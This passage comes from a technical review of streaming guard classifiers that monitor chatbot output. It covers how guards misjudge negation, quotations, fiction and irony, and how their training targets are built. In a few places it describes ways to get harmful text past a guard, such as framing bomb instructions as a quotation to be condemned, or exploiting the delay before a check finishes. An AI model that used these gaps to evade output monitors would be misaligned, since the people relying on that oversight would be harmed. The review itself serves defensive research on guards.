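| FreoStream | 0.6 billion | Response so far and a predicted continuation | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| FreoStream without the closer look | 0.6 billion | Response so far | 28.7% | 20.9% |

The difference between the two small Qwen3Guard versions, 11.3 percentage points with GPT-4o and 3.7 with DeepSeek-R1, is a rough estimate of the effect of missing context. It is rough because the two versions were trained differently and the streaming version can make a mistake at every token.

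FreoStream refused far fewer requests than the small guard that read the finished response (7.2% compared with 17.1%). A predicted ending can't contain more information about an answer than the real ending, so this further drop must have another cause. Reasoning before the verdict probably helped. The extra training may also have helped, since about 40% of the examples came from OR-Bench, which also supplied one of the four test sets. However, refusals fell on the other three sets as well.

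Requiring two unsafe verdicts also reduces false stops automatically, because the closer look can only cancel an alarm. It seems to have cancelled few correct alarms. With GPT-4o, 12.5% of attempts to trick the chatbot into a harmful answer succeeded against FreoStream, compared with 12.0% when Wang and colleagues removed the closer look.

They removed the prediction and the reasoning together, so their results can't show how much the prediction contributed. A better test would run the closer look with no continuation, with the predicted continuation and with the real one. The improvement from adding the real continuation would measure the effect of missing context, and the result with the predicted continuation would show how much of that improvement a forecast can provide.

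The results of the 8-billion-parameter streaming guard suggest that larger models may need such help less. The guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), which reads complete texts, wrongly flagged only 4.8% of a set of harmless prompts that contain harmful-sounding words, such as "kill" for ending a computer process. Guards are making fewer comprehension errors, so missing context accounts for a larger share of the errors that remain.

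### Quotations that do harm anyway

Wang and colleagues give an example of what they consider a corrected mistake. A user asks for a step-by-step guide to a hypothetical fraud, for educational purposes. The streaming guard flags the answer partway through, but FreoStream lets it continue on the grounds that the scenario is for analysis and not for committing real fraud. Whether this was right depends on whether the steps would work, because a fraudster could follow working steps even if the user asked for them for educational purposes.

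An insult or a false claim gets much of its force from a speaker who means it, so attributing it to someone else and rebutting it can remove most of the harm. But a stolen password or a working recipe for a poison is just as usable in quotation marks. A guard that stops the text there has made no mistake, because attributing the quotation later would not undo the harm.

One practical way to judge a quotation is to ask whether a reader could act on it without believing the speaker. Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they count successful attacks. They instruct their automated judge to treat an answer as safe if it merely mentions a harmful topic, and as harmful if it gives usable instructions or personal information that could cause harm.

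A guard that has learned to excuse quotations could be easy to exploit. Someone could ask a chatbot to quote a bomb-making manual and then condemn it. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that people can use mention to hide their real intentions, and their instructions to GPT-4 covered only hate speech and misinformation. The chatbot also keeps writing while FreoStream runs its closer check, so a system without a buffer could show all the bomb-making steps before the check finishes.

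## What do fiction, irony and late changes of frame do to a forecast?

A frame shows readers how to take a whole passage, for example as a story, a satire, a training exercise or a warning, much as words such as "said a healer" show them how to take one sentence. Changing the frame can change how harmful readers judge the passage to be, even if every word inside it stays the same.

### Where the frame appears

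Take an invented ransom note: "Leave the money under the bridge by midnight, or you will never see your dog again."

| Where the frame appears | Text | Most likely reading after "dog again" |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Chapter four. Under the door lay a note: "Leave the money … your dog again." | A threat in a story |
| At the end | Leave the money … your dog again. This was message three in our staff training on extortion. Did you report it? | A real threat |
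| Nowhere | Leave the money … your dog again. | A real threat, though it could be a line from a play |

If the frame comes at the start, the forecast of harm should already be low when the threat appears, and a guard that stops the text there has misclassified it. If the frame comes at the end, even an ideal forecaster would give the note a high score until the text mentions the training course. If the frame never appears, some uncertainty remains after the last word, because the judge has to guess what the writer meant and another judge may guess differently.

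The user's prompt often frames a chatbot's answer. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs the same requests with different purposes. For example, a user asks for examples of comedic satire either as a comedy writer preparing a show or to mock specific groups. If the chatbot gives the same answer both times, a guard that reads only the answer can't distinguish the two cases. A guard that also reads the prompt can, but it has to decide whether to rely on the stated purpose.

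### A peanut in love

People might apply a story's frame as they read, or they might first take each sentence literally and adjust for the story afterwards. Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2006), in *When Peanuts Fall in Love*, tested this with 60 spoken Dutch stories of six sentences each. In one, a psychotherapist sees a client with emotional problems. The client was a sailor for half the listeners and a yacht for the other half.

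In one experiment, 24 students needed only a few sentences to accept a story in which a psychotherapist's client was a yacht instead of a sailor. Researchers analysed the students' N400, the brain response to words that fit poorly. In the first sentence, "yacht" produced a larger N400 than "sailor". By the third sentence, when the psychotherapist consoled the client, the two nouns no longer produced reliably different responses. The verb "consoled" still caused slightly more difficulty in the yacht version, but the corresponding verb in the fifth sentence did not.

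A second experiment, with 42 students, used words that were new to the story, which ruled out the possibility that listeners in the first had simply got used to hearing the word "yacht". The students heard about a peanut who sang and danced because of a girl he had just met, and then heard either that "the peanut was salted" or that he "was in love". "Salted" produced the larger N400, even though real peanuts are often salted and cannot be in love.

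Readers can therefore use a frame immediately, without first interpreting the text literally. This makes it harder to excuse a guard that flags a murder halfway through a detective story by saying that people also need the whole story to understand it. But the stories described impossible events rather than harmful ones, and the N400 reflects how easily people make sense of a word, not whether they approve of what it describes. The listeners also had no reason to doubt the frame, whereas a moderator sometimes does.

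### Why a story excuses some harm and not the rest

The harm of a threat depends on a speaker who might carry it out and a target who might be frightened. When a villain in a novel threatens to burn down the castle, both are invented. But if the villain explains how to make a poison and the method works, a reader can use it. As with quotations, it helps to ask whether someone could act on the words without believing the speaker.

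Fiction about real people can also do harm. A short story in which a named classmate dies horribly may frighten the classmate, and one that includes her home address causes lasting harm. A guard should therefore not lower its forecast by the same amount for everything in a story. The fictional frame should lower the forecast a lot for a villain's threat, slightly for cruelty towards a real person, and not at all for a working recipe.

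A fictional frame can still give some warning of a recipe. Thrillers often mention poison but seldom give exact quantities, since the plot doesn't need them. Such details may stand out, as "salted" did in the peanut's love story, because they are accurate about the real world but out of place in the fictional one.

A writer can also step out of the fiction. Suppose a story about a man who drowns his business partner ends with "And that, Tom, is what I have planned for you on Monday." The last sentence turns a harmless story into a threat. When a text is presented as fiction at the start, a forecaster should lower the predicted chance of harm, but not to zero.

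### Is an invented threat harmful?

Published safety policies differ in how much invented content they allow, and sometimes rules within the same policy differ too. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system in which language models judge texts against a written policy. The paper lists cases where the system's judgments differed from a dataset's labels, including two texts labeled safe that the system judged unsafe. The system cited rules from a policy by MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes safety tests.

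| Text | Rule that the system cited | Does the quoted rule depend on the frame? |
|---|---|---|
| An invented news report that a member of the US Congress took bribes and bought illegal weapons | No false allegations "presented as fact about a real person" | Yes, because an obvious satire doesn't present its claims as fact |
| A realistic bomb threat written from the perpetrator's point of view | No "threats or encouragement of physical harm" | No |

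*CourtGuard* treats both original labels as mistakes, but the first is debatable. The report opens with an unnamed "prominent US congress member", so it may not be about a real person, and a reader who recognised it as satire could reasonably call it safe. The system's verdict on the bomb threat is easier to defend, because someone could copy the threat and send it to a school, which makes it closer to a working instruction than to a villain's speech.

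A strict reading of the second rule would also prohibit many ordinary thrillers. A developer who wants a guard to allow them has to write an exception into the policy or rely on the judge to supply it. If the policy doesn't state the exception, two judges can fully understand a finished story and still label it differently, so a forecaster can't match both.

### How do current systems handle stories and satire?

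There is little direct evidence on how often guards misjudge fiction. *Beyond Automation* (2025) describes one incident, in which a user wrote a game-like scenario about Jing Ke, who tried to assassinate the king of Qin in 227 BCE. The AI system mistook it for a real escort mission with violent intent and interrupted the story with a safety response. It later recognized the scenario as fiction, but the interruption had already broken the story's tone. This was a comprehension error, since the date alone should have shown that nobody was in danger.

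Frontier chatbots rarely refuse to discuss controversial books. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) reports 40,800 tests of six models on 400 books. According to the American Library Association, people had tried to restrict half of these books, including *Lolita*, *Beloved* and *1984*. The models declined to discuss the restricted half in only 0.07% of cases, but they added cautionary language 8 to 15 percentage points more often than for the other books. Changing the wording of the prompt alone could shift this gap by up to 19 points. Discussing a famous novel is probably easier than judging a new scene as a chatbot writes it, because the model's training data already identifies the novel as fiction and describes how it ends.

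Automatic toxicity ratings are a poor guide to satire. In *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025), three older language models turned serious headlines into satirical ones. The ratings marked 82% to 83% of the serious headlines as toxic and 78% to 89% of the satirical ones. They also differed little between satirical headlines that people found funny and those they didn't. Some of the headlines may really have been offensive, so these figures aren't error rates. But a measure that marks so many serious headlines as toxic is of little use for testing whether a classifier recognises satire.

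### Jokes that change their meaning at the last word

The frame of a joke often becomes clear only at the end. Coulson and Kutas (2001), in *Getting it*, studied what happens when readers reach the word that reveals it. In one of their sentences, a woman reads so much about the dangers of smoking that she decides to give up the habit. The joke version changes only the last word, so that she decides to give up the reading.

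To separate the reinterpretation from surprise, the researchers made both endings equally unexpected. When 45 other people completed the sentences, about 3% gave the joke ending and about 3% gave the ordinary one. If these shares are treated as probabilities, each ending had a surprisal of roughly 5 bits.

Researchers then recorded the brain responses of 28 students as they read 30 jokes and 30 ordinary versions. Joke endings produced a larger N400, but only in sentences where most people had expected the same word. Students who understood the jokes well also showed a slower response over the left side of the head, from 500 to 900 milliseconds after the last word. Coulson and Kutas suggest that this slower response reflects reinterpreting the sentence. This supports the earlier point that surprisal is a poor measure of how much a word changes a text's meaning.

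The students saw each sentence one word at a time, at two words per second, and couldn't look back. They then judged a statement about it true or false. The better half averaged 83% correct on the jokes and the other half 64%, where guessing would give 50%. All but one of the 28 students scored at least 83% on the ordinary sentences, so the weaker half could read well but often didn't get the joke.

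People look back when they can. *Humor experience facilitates ongoing cognitive tasks* summarises later experiments with similar jokes, such as one about a woman who never forgets a dress (rather than a face). Readers spent longer on the last word of the jokes and returned to earlier parts of the sentence more often. Annotators with the finished text can also look back, but some will probably still miss the change of frame and label the literal meaning.

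A streaming guard can't see the punch line in advance, and rollouts would often miss it too. If a model produced a particular ending 3% of the time, 16 rollouts would have a 61% chance of all missing it. That may not matter much, because an ending that rare should barely affect the forecast. In a collection of jokes, though, a forecast should allow for some kind of twist, even if the specific twist is unpredictable. When the context identifies the text as jokes, a guard can therefore be slower to flag an alarming set-up.

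### Irony that nobody announces

Irony can cause a guard to flag harmless text or miss harmful text. "Great idea, put the toaster in the bath" looks like dangerous advice, but the speaker is usually rejecting the idea, while "Well done, genius" is usually an insult phrased as praise. Many ironic remarks contain no sign of irony, and readers recognise them only by comparing them with the situation.

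Filik and Moxey (2010), in *The on-line processing of written irony*, tracked people's eyes as they read ironic and sincere comments. A character might say that many people had come to see a celebrity when hardly anyone had. The next sentence contained a pronoun such as "they", which could refer to the people who came or those who stayed away. Readers spent longer on ironic comments than sincere ones. After an ironic comment, they found the pronoun equally easy to follow whether it fit the literal or the ironic meaning, which suggests that they kept both in mind.

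Not all later studies find that irony slows readers down. Wu and Wang (2022), in *The roles of social status information in irony comprehension*, found that 36 Mandarin speakers had more difficulty with ironic statements than with literal ones, especially when the speaker was addressing a superior. Another Chinese experiment, *Context and working memory capacity affect the processing of written irony* (2026), found no overall difference between the two. Ironic praise, in which harsh words express approval, took longer to read than ironic criticism, but only when the context clashed weakly with the words.

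Ironic praise can cause false stops because its words are negative. If someone tells a friend who has just won a race, "You're a disgrace, I hate you", a reader who knows about the race will probably recognise the affection, but a guard that reads only this message can't. Waiting for the end of the message may not help, because the evidence is in the situation or earlier in the conversation.

Recognising irony doesn't settle whether it is harmful. Filik, Brightman and colleagues (2017), in *The emotional impact of verbal irony*, had people read stories in which one character criticises another, who is then hurt. At first, readers found the hurt reaction easier to accept after ironic criticism than after literal criticism, but this reversed later in their reading. So the apparent harm of an ironic remark can depend on when one measures it, even for the same reader. Two annotators who recognise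 the irony may also disagree about how much it would hurt.

### When no single sentence is harmful

Some texts become harmful gradually. A farewell speech might tease a colleague about being late, then about his clothes, his cooking, his divorce and so on. One joke is friendly, but ten in a row may be cruel, and people would disagree about which one went too far.

A rough calculation shows how the forecast could rise. Suppose that 5% of farewell speeches end up cruel, and that each teasing remark is 1.5 times as common in those speeches as in the others. If the remarks are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the odds of a cruel speech by 1.5:

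$$\text{odds after } k \text{ remarks} = \frac{1}{19} \times 1.5^{k}$$

The forecast is 21% after four remarks, 57% after eight and 75% after ten. No remark raises it by more than about 10 percentage points. A guard that scored each sentence separately would flag none of them, but if it scored the whole speech so far, its forecast would pass 50% at the eighth remark. Real remarks aren't independent, so the forecast would probably rise less smoothly.

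*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that reads a chatbot's internal activity and scores the risk after each token, before the user can see that token. It stops the answer once the score exceeds 0.5. In one real example, a user asks for euphemistic ways to ridicule someone's weight, and the chatbot responds with a list of taunts that it presents as light-hearted.

| Point in the answer | What happened |
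|---|---|
| Tokens 1–104 | The user received four suggestions |
| Token 105 | The risk score passed 0.5 for the first time, and the guard stopped the answer |
| Tokens 106–236 | In a test run without the stop, the chatbot gave the rest of six further suggestions and a closing reassurance, and the score peaked at 0.97 |

The alarm came at token 105, which was a formatting mark and not a harmful word. The score had been rising as the suggestions accumulated. Checking every token before release kept the rest of the list from the user, but the first four suggestions still appeared because the guard had not yet scored the answer as unsafe.

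Whether the alarm came too late depends on the task. A boundary detector could reasonably treat the first suggestion as mild and wait for more, but a forecaster should probably have assigned a high risk of harm from the start, because the guard also received the prompt, which openly asked for ridicule.

The same guard let through a 424-token answer about online violence, and the answer's score never rose above 0.0036 even though it contained phrases such as "violent rhetoric". Wei and colleagues selected both examples from six hand-picked prompts to show the guard working well, so they don't indicate how often it succeeds.

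One feature of the guard suits gradual harm better than late reversals. During training, it incurs a small penalty whenever its risk score $p$ falls from one token to the next:

$$\max(p_{t-1} - p_t,\; 0)$$

This makes sense for the ridicule, since a reassuring last line doesn't take back ten taunts. But after the warning in the grout-cleaning tip, the forecast should fall from 0.4 to 0.01. An ideal forecast has an expected change of zero, so if it could never fall, it could never rise either. A score that only rises can still sensibly measure the harm a text has already done. When Wei and colleagues trained the guard on one dataset with and without the penalty, F1 differed by less than 0.1 points out of 100. That result doesn't show how the penalty affects texts that retract a dangerous opening.

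### Which constructions reward waiting?

The table covers negation, quotation and frames. "Waiting one sentence" means reading to the end of the next sentence before deciding whether to stop the text. The answers assume a guard that understands the words it has already read.

| Construction | What the prefix suggests | What the ending does | Would waiting one sentence help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation before the act ("Do not mix …") | A warning | Usually confirms it | Not needed |
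| Negation at the end ("… under no circumstances") | Bad advice | Reverses the advice | Yes |
| Japanese or Korean negation after the verb stem | Advice that could go either way | Settles it within a few syllables | Yes |
| Condition after the advice ("if your doctor has told you to") | Risky advice | Makes it acceptable | Yes |
| Condition after a promise ("unless you stop paying me") | A promise | Turns it into a threat | Yes |
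| Retraction ("Never do this") | An instruction | Turns it into a warning | Yes, unless it comes later still |
| Speaker named after the reported words | The writer's own advice | Attributes it and may reject it | Usually, but not in a long quotation |
| Hateful words quoted after a sign of disapproval | Criticism of the words | Usually confirms it | Not needed |
| Request repeated before a refusal | Help with the request | Declines to help | Usually |
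| Slur from an unidentified speaker | Contempt or pride | Often leaves it open | Rarely |
| Threat in an announced story | Harmless fiction | Usually confirms it | Not needed |
| Story that turns on a real person | Harmless fiction | Turns it into a threat | Only just before the turn |
| Training exercise revealed at the end | A real threat | Makes it harmless | Only if the explanation comes next |
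| One-line joke | An ordinary statement | Changes its meaning | Yes |
| Irony without any sign of it | The literal meaning | Often leaves it open | Rarely; earlier conversation may help more |
| Ridicule that builds up | Mild teasing | Adds more teasing | Very little |
| Working instructions or a private address, in any frame | Lasting harm | Can't undo it | No |

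## How are classifiers trained to judge an unfinished text?

A guard's training largely determines whether it waits for a retraction or stops at the first alarming word. Developers train a classifier on many texts labeled with the correct answers, adjusting it to lower its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the correct ones. The correct answer for a finished text is the final judgment, but developers must decide what counts as correct for a prefix, and they have made several different choices.

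Suppose a user asks how to tell whether wild mushrooms are edible, and the training data contain two answers:

*There is an old test for wild mushrooms. Cook them with a silver spoon. If the spoon stays bright, they are safe to eat.*

*There is an old test for wild mushrooms. Cook them with a silver spoon. If the spoon stays bright, that proves nothing, because deadly ones leave it bright too.*

The first answer could kill someone and the second is a useful warning, but they are identical up to "bright". The table shows the scores a classifier would learn to give each answer, where 1 means harmful and 0 means safe. The 0.25 is an invented value.

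| What the classifier learns to give | "stays bright," in the harmful answer | "stays bright," in the safe answer | End of the harmful answer | End of the safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The final label of the whole answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the prefix is already unsafe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the latest word is a harmful one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The share of continuations that end harmful | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
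| The state of the text after each full sentence | No label | No label | Unsafe | Safe |

### Copying the final label

The simplest method gives every prefix of a text the label of the finished text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used it to train a guard classifier at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They generated the training data from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training writes prompts that fit the list, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Translation and paraphrasing then add variety. If the policy changes, the developers can rewrite the list and generate new data.

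The guard that checks answers is a language model with an extra output, which gives a score $p_t$ after every token. Leaving aside a term that keeps the model practising ordinary next-token prediction, the loss for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y, p_t)$$

where $y$ is the final label. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p_t$ if the text is harmful and $-\ln(1-p_t)$ if it is safe. A score of 0.9 therefore adds about 0.1 to the loss for a harmful text and 2.3 for a safe one.

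The two mushroom answers have the same opening but contradictory labels, so the classifier's loss on that opening is lowest when it predicts 0.5. More generally, if $h$ out of 100 training texts with the same opening are harmful, the loss is lowest when the classifier predicts $h/100$. Training with copies of the final label therefore teaches the classifier to approximate $V(t)$, the ideal forecast, for the mix of texts in its training data.

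This method rewards good forecasts and doesn't require anyone to mark where the harm begins. However, having too many harmful texts in training inflates the scores. Another weakness is that a long opening rarely occurs twice in the training data, so the classifier usually gets a single label for it, 0 or 1, and has to learn from similar openings what proportion of such texts turn out harmful.

Sharma and colleagues also changed how the loss treats scores that fall. A guard that has stopped an answer can't take the decision back, so they gradually replaced each score with the highest score so far:

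$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s)$$

$z_t$ is the classifier's raw score after token $t$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The running maximum improved performance, but it can make training unstable because the classifier gets feedback only from the highest-scoring token, so its weight $\omega$ rises gradually from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

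Suppose the opening and each ending of the mushroom answers are 20 tokens long. If the classifier gives the opening a score of $p$, the running maximum can't fall below $p$ during the safe ending, so an overly high score adds to the loss for 40 tokens instead of 20. With the running maximum, the loss is lowest when the opening scores one third instead of one half. If the endings were 60 tokens long, it would be lowest at 0.2. The classifier learns to give lower scores while an answer could still turn out safe, but its scores are no longer calibrated forecasts.

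### Keeping a harmless opening near zero

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that a harmless opening should score near 0, even if both harmful and safe answers begin with it. Their classifier is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the chatbot's hidden states, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes each token.

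They first average the raw scores over the last 16 tokens, so that one unusual token can't cause an alarm:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

They then give each position a weight that increases with its averaged score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\text{BCE}\bigl(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\bigr), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s}\exp(\bar{z}_{s}/\tau)}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. A score of −3 corresponds to a probability of about 5%, and a score of 3 to about 95%. In a text with one position at each score, the loss gives the higher-scoring position about 400 times as much weight.

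The table compares the total loss on the two mushroom answers for three ways of scoring the opening. For simplicity, the opening and the ending each count as one position, and the classifier judges both endings correctly with 95% confidence.

| Score for the shared opening | Loss if both positions count equally | Loss with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.60 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 1.60 | 3.09 |

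With equal weights, 50% is the best of the three choices, but with the new weights, 5% is best because the low score at the start of the harmful answer adds almost nothing to the loss. The new weights also penalize a confident false alarm at the start of the safe answer much more heavily, which makes sense if a single alarm ends the text.

The low score is an improvement if the probe is meant to be a boundary detector, since the opening contains nothing harmful. But if the probe is meant to forecast how the answer will end, and half of such answers end up harmful, the correct score is 50%. A probe trained this way won't give that score. The loss also does little to make the probe detect harm early, because a harmful text adds little to the loss as long as the probe gives a high score to at least a few of its tokens.

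Averaging can also delay the alarm. If the raw score jumped from −3 to 3 at the word "they", the 16-token average would take eight tokens to reach 0, which corresponds to 50%. By then the user could have read "they are safe to eat". In use, the probe replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which needs only one stored number. The delay then depends on how quickly old scores lose weight in the average.

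Cunningham and colleagues compared several versions of the probe, with each one's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. The version with both weighting and averaging missed the fewest harmful answers. It also did better than versions trained with the running maximum, whether introduced gradually or used throughout. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked better than using much shorter or longer windows. However, the researchers counted a harmful answer as caught if the probe flagged it at any point, so the comparison doesn't show whether the weighting delays alarms.

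### Marking where the harm begins

Boundary labels count the mushroom opening as safe in both answers, which removes the contradiction. The difficulty is finding the boundary, since labelling texts token by token is slow and expensive. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an automatic procedure for answers that already have an "unsafe" or "controversial" label:

1. Several language models write continuations of the answer from each token.
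2. The full-text version of Qwen3Guard classifies the completed answers. The token passes this test if at least 85% of them are unsafe or controversial.
3. A larger language model judges whether the prefix up to that token is already unsafe on its own.
4. The first token to pass both tests becomes the boundary. Earlier tokens count as safe, and the boundary and all later tokens get the answer's original label.

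The Qwen team chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotations in a pilot experiment. In the harmful mushroom answer, the boundary would probably fall at "eat". After "stays bright", too few continuations would be harmful, and the prefix contains nothing unsafe yet.

The larger model judges whether harm is present, and the 85% rule is a test of whether later text is likely to undo it. A private address passes this test at once because no continuation can take it back. The grout-cleaning tip fails after "scrub it in" if only 80 out of 100 texts that begin this way end unsafe. A classifier trained on these labels is therefore trained to flag harm that is already there and likely to remain. It is trained not to flag "To build a bomb, first you must", although an early alarm there might be useful.

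The contradiction returns when a text reverses itself late. Suppose one answer gives a dangerous tip and then retracts it, while another gives the same tip and stops. The first answer is safe as a whole, so the procedure doesn't search it for a boundary and presumably labels all its tokens safe. In the second, the same words can be labeled unsafe. A classifier trained on both would have to give those words a score in between.

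Chance also tends to make the boundary too early, because the procedure takes the first token that passes. Suppose the true share of harmful continuations is 75% at each of five successive tokens, and the models write 16 continuations for each. Each token would have about a one in five chance of reaching 85% by luck, and at least one of the five would reach it about two times in three. The second test limits this error, but only if the prefix isn't yet unsafe.

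The streaming guard learns from these labels with a loss averaged over all tokens in the answer. In a 300-token answer, placing the boundary between safe and unsafe text five tokens late mislabels less than 2% of the tokens, so the loss only weakly penalizes the delay. The guard flags an answer only after it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe, so that a single misclassified token doesn't trigger it.

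### Labelling nouns, verbs and adjectives

Li and colleagues label individual words instead. They train their guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, on FineHarm, a collection of 29,000 prompts and responses that they built for this purpose. A language model splits each response into sentences and labels each sentence harmful or harmless. The team discards responses whose sentence labels contradict the label of the whole. Software then identifies each word's part of speech. Nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences are labeled harmful, and all other words benign. About a third of the words in harmful responses are labeled harmful.

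This shortcut takes little work but is crude. If the language model labels the last sentence of the harmful mushroom answer as harmful, then "spoon", "stays" and "bright" get a harmful label along with "safe" and "eat". In the other answer, "spoon", "stays" and "bright" follow the same words but get a benign label. The guard therefore partly learns to predict how the sentence will end, even though the labels look like boundary labels. Words such as "if" and "unless" can never get a harmful label, although they often determine whether a sentence is a promise or a threat.

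Li and colleagues chose to label words by part of speech after trying two other methods. One marked words whose probability differed greatly between a safety-trained model and an uncensored version of it. The other asked GPT-4o mini to make a response harmless by deleting words, and marked the words it deleted. On inspection, neither method gave reasonable labels. Guards trained on these two sets of labels reached average F1 scores of 90 and 93 out of 100, compared with 98 for the part-of-speech labels. But these scores measure only whether the guard classified the whole response correctly, not whether it flagged the right words, so a guard that flagged "spoon" would score as well as one that flagged "eat".

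The guard's loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{whole}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}} = -\ln(1 - h + hm)$$

The first part compares the score for each token with its word's label, and the second compares a score for the whole response, $h$, with the final label. The third links $h$ to the highest score of any single token, $m$. If $h$ is 1 and $m$ is 0.1, the third part is 2.3, which pushes the guard to label at least one word harmful when it scores the response as harmful. If $h$ is 0, the third part is 0 for any $m$, so only the word labels train the guard to give low scores to the words in a safe response. Removing the third part lowered average F1 by between 1 and 5 points, depending on the size of the guard.

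The developers discard the whole-response score after training. The guard then counts the tokens it has classified as harmful and stops the response when the count reaches a limit, which was four in the main experiments. This allows for a few isolated mistakes, but the count never goes down, so longer safe responses are more likely to be stopped by mistake. If the guard misclassified one harmless token in 200 at random, it would stop about 0.2% of safe 100-token responses and about 14% of safe 400-token ones. Li and colleagues recommend a low limit for children's services and a higher one for customer service. They acknowledge that their labels may miss harm that depends on meaning and context in more complex ways.

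### Averaging possible endings

Kavumba and colleagues train their guard, StreamGuard, to predict the harmfulness of the finished answer from a prefix. Two Llama 3 models and two Qwen2.5 models each generate four continuations of the prefix, and the full-text version of Qwen3Guard judges the 16 completed answers. The average of these judgments is the training target for that prefix. At the last token, the target is the actual label of the finished answer.

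If the continuations came from the same source as the training answers, this target would lead to the same forecast as copying the final label, because many final labels of 0 and 1 also average out to $V(t)$. But this target is less noisy. If $V(t)$ is 0.25 after "stays bright", a single final label is typically off by about 0.43, and the average of 16 rollouts by about 0.11. The method requires generating 16 extra answers for each prefix, and the forecast still depends on which models write them.

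Kavumba and colleagues also tried using the maximum or minimum of the 16 judgments instead of the average. If the judge answers only yes or no, the maximum is 1 if at least one continuation is harmful, so a prefix with a true risk of 5% would get a target of 1 about 56% of the time. The minimum is 1 only if all 16 are harmful, so a prefix with a true risk of 90% would get a target of 1 about 19% of the time. Either target could suit a developer who cares much more about one kind of error, but neither estimates the risk.

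The table shows how these choices affected the 8-billion-parameter guard. The "on time" column gives the share of harmful answers that the guard flagged by the end of the sentence where the harm began. False alarms were measured on harmless answers that share many words with harmful requests.

| Training target | On time | Never flagged | False alarms | Average F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
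| Average, four models | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Maximum, four models | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
| Minimum, four models | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 80.9 |
| Average, Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 80.9 |
| Average, Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 80.4 |

As expected, the maximum made the guard quicker to flag answers and the minimum made it slower. The choice of rollout model affected timing almost as much, probably because the Qwen model ended more of its continuations safely. The two single-model versions differed in false alarms by about as much as training runs vary, so that difference may be due to chance. Using four models gave the best average F1, but not the earliest alarms.

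Developers can run fewer rollouts by skipping most tokens. A version trained with a target at roughly every eighth token had the same average F1 as the main version, which used more targets near the start. The targets are also attached to pieces of text rather than to one model's tokens, so Kavumba and colleagues could reuse them to train guards based on models that split text into tokens differently.

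StreamGuard's average F1 was 1.5 points higher than that of the streaming Qwen3Guard of the same size. This is only weak evidence that forecasting is the better target, because the two guards also differ in their base model and training data. A fairer test would train two copies of one model on the same answers, each with a different target.

Several of these guards are trained on many examples of chatbots complying with harmful requests, but few or none of chatbots making dangerous mistakes when answering harmless ones. Kavumba and colleagues generate rollouts only for unsafe prompts, because all the unsafe answers in their data come from such prompts. Their data therefore contain no example like the first mushroom answer, since asking about edible mushrooms is harmless. In FineHarm, only 160 of the 12,837 harmful responses answer harmless prompts.

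### Using the words the chatbot didn't choose

A guard that reads only the words can't tell the mushroom answers apart when they have only reached "stays bright". The chatbot's probabilities for the next word might help. The answer will probably end in a warning if the chatbot gives "that" a probability of 70% and "they" 20%, and probably won't if those numbers are swapped.

Huang and colleagues train a classifier, ProbGuard, on the chatbot's predictions for the next token. At each step, they take the 50 most likely tokens, convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average these lists, giving more weight to the likelier tokens. ProbGuard's input is the user's prompt and the resulting sequence of averages. It is trained to predict the share of 16 continuations, written by the same chatbot, that the team's own small judge classifies as unsafe.

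The averages replace the words that the chatbot chose. If two answers first differ where one has "they" and the other has "that", ProbGuard's input is identical at that step and differs only at the next one. This one-token delay is usually harmless, though it could matter if the guard had to approve each token before the user saw it.

Most of ProbGuard's improvement over the 13 other methods that Huang and colleagues tested came from training on the right target, which those methods had not done. On one combination of chatbot and prompts, the best of the other methods had an average squared error of 0.115, measured against the sampled shares. A version of ProbGuard that read the chosen words had an error of 0.016, and the full version, which used the probabilities, reduced this only slightly, to 0.014. On two other chatbots, using the probabilities reduced the error by about a fifth.

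Sixteen continuations give only a rough estimate of the risk. Estimates from 16 continuations typically differed by 0.07 from estimates based on 128, and 3.6% of prefixes changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse. Using 32 continuations reduced the error to 0.05 but took twice the computation.

These errors can also be used to estimate how uncertain the endings were. The sampling error depends on $V(1-V)$, and working backwards from it gives an average $V(1-V)$ of about 0.09 for these ten-token prefixes. This is the lowest average error that any forecast of the actual endings could achieve. ProbGuard's error of 0.014 against the sampled shares would correspond to about 0.10 against the actual endings.

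ProbGuard is trained on a narrow range of cases, using 3,000 harmful prompts and only the first 5 to 15 tokens of each answer. Its calibration tests stop at 20 tokens, before the mushroom answers diverge at about 22. The guard also needs the chatbot's next-token probabilities, which a company that rents its chatbot from another firm may not receive.

### Cutting only at the ends of sentences

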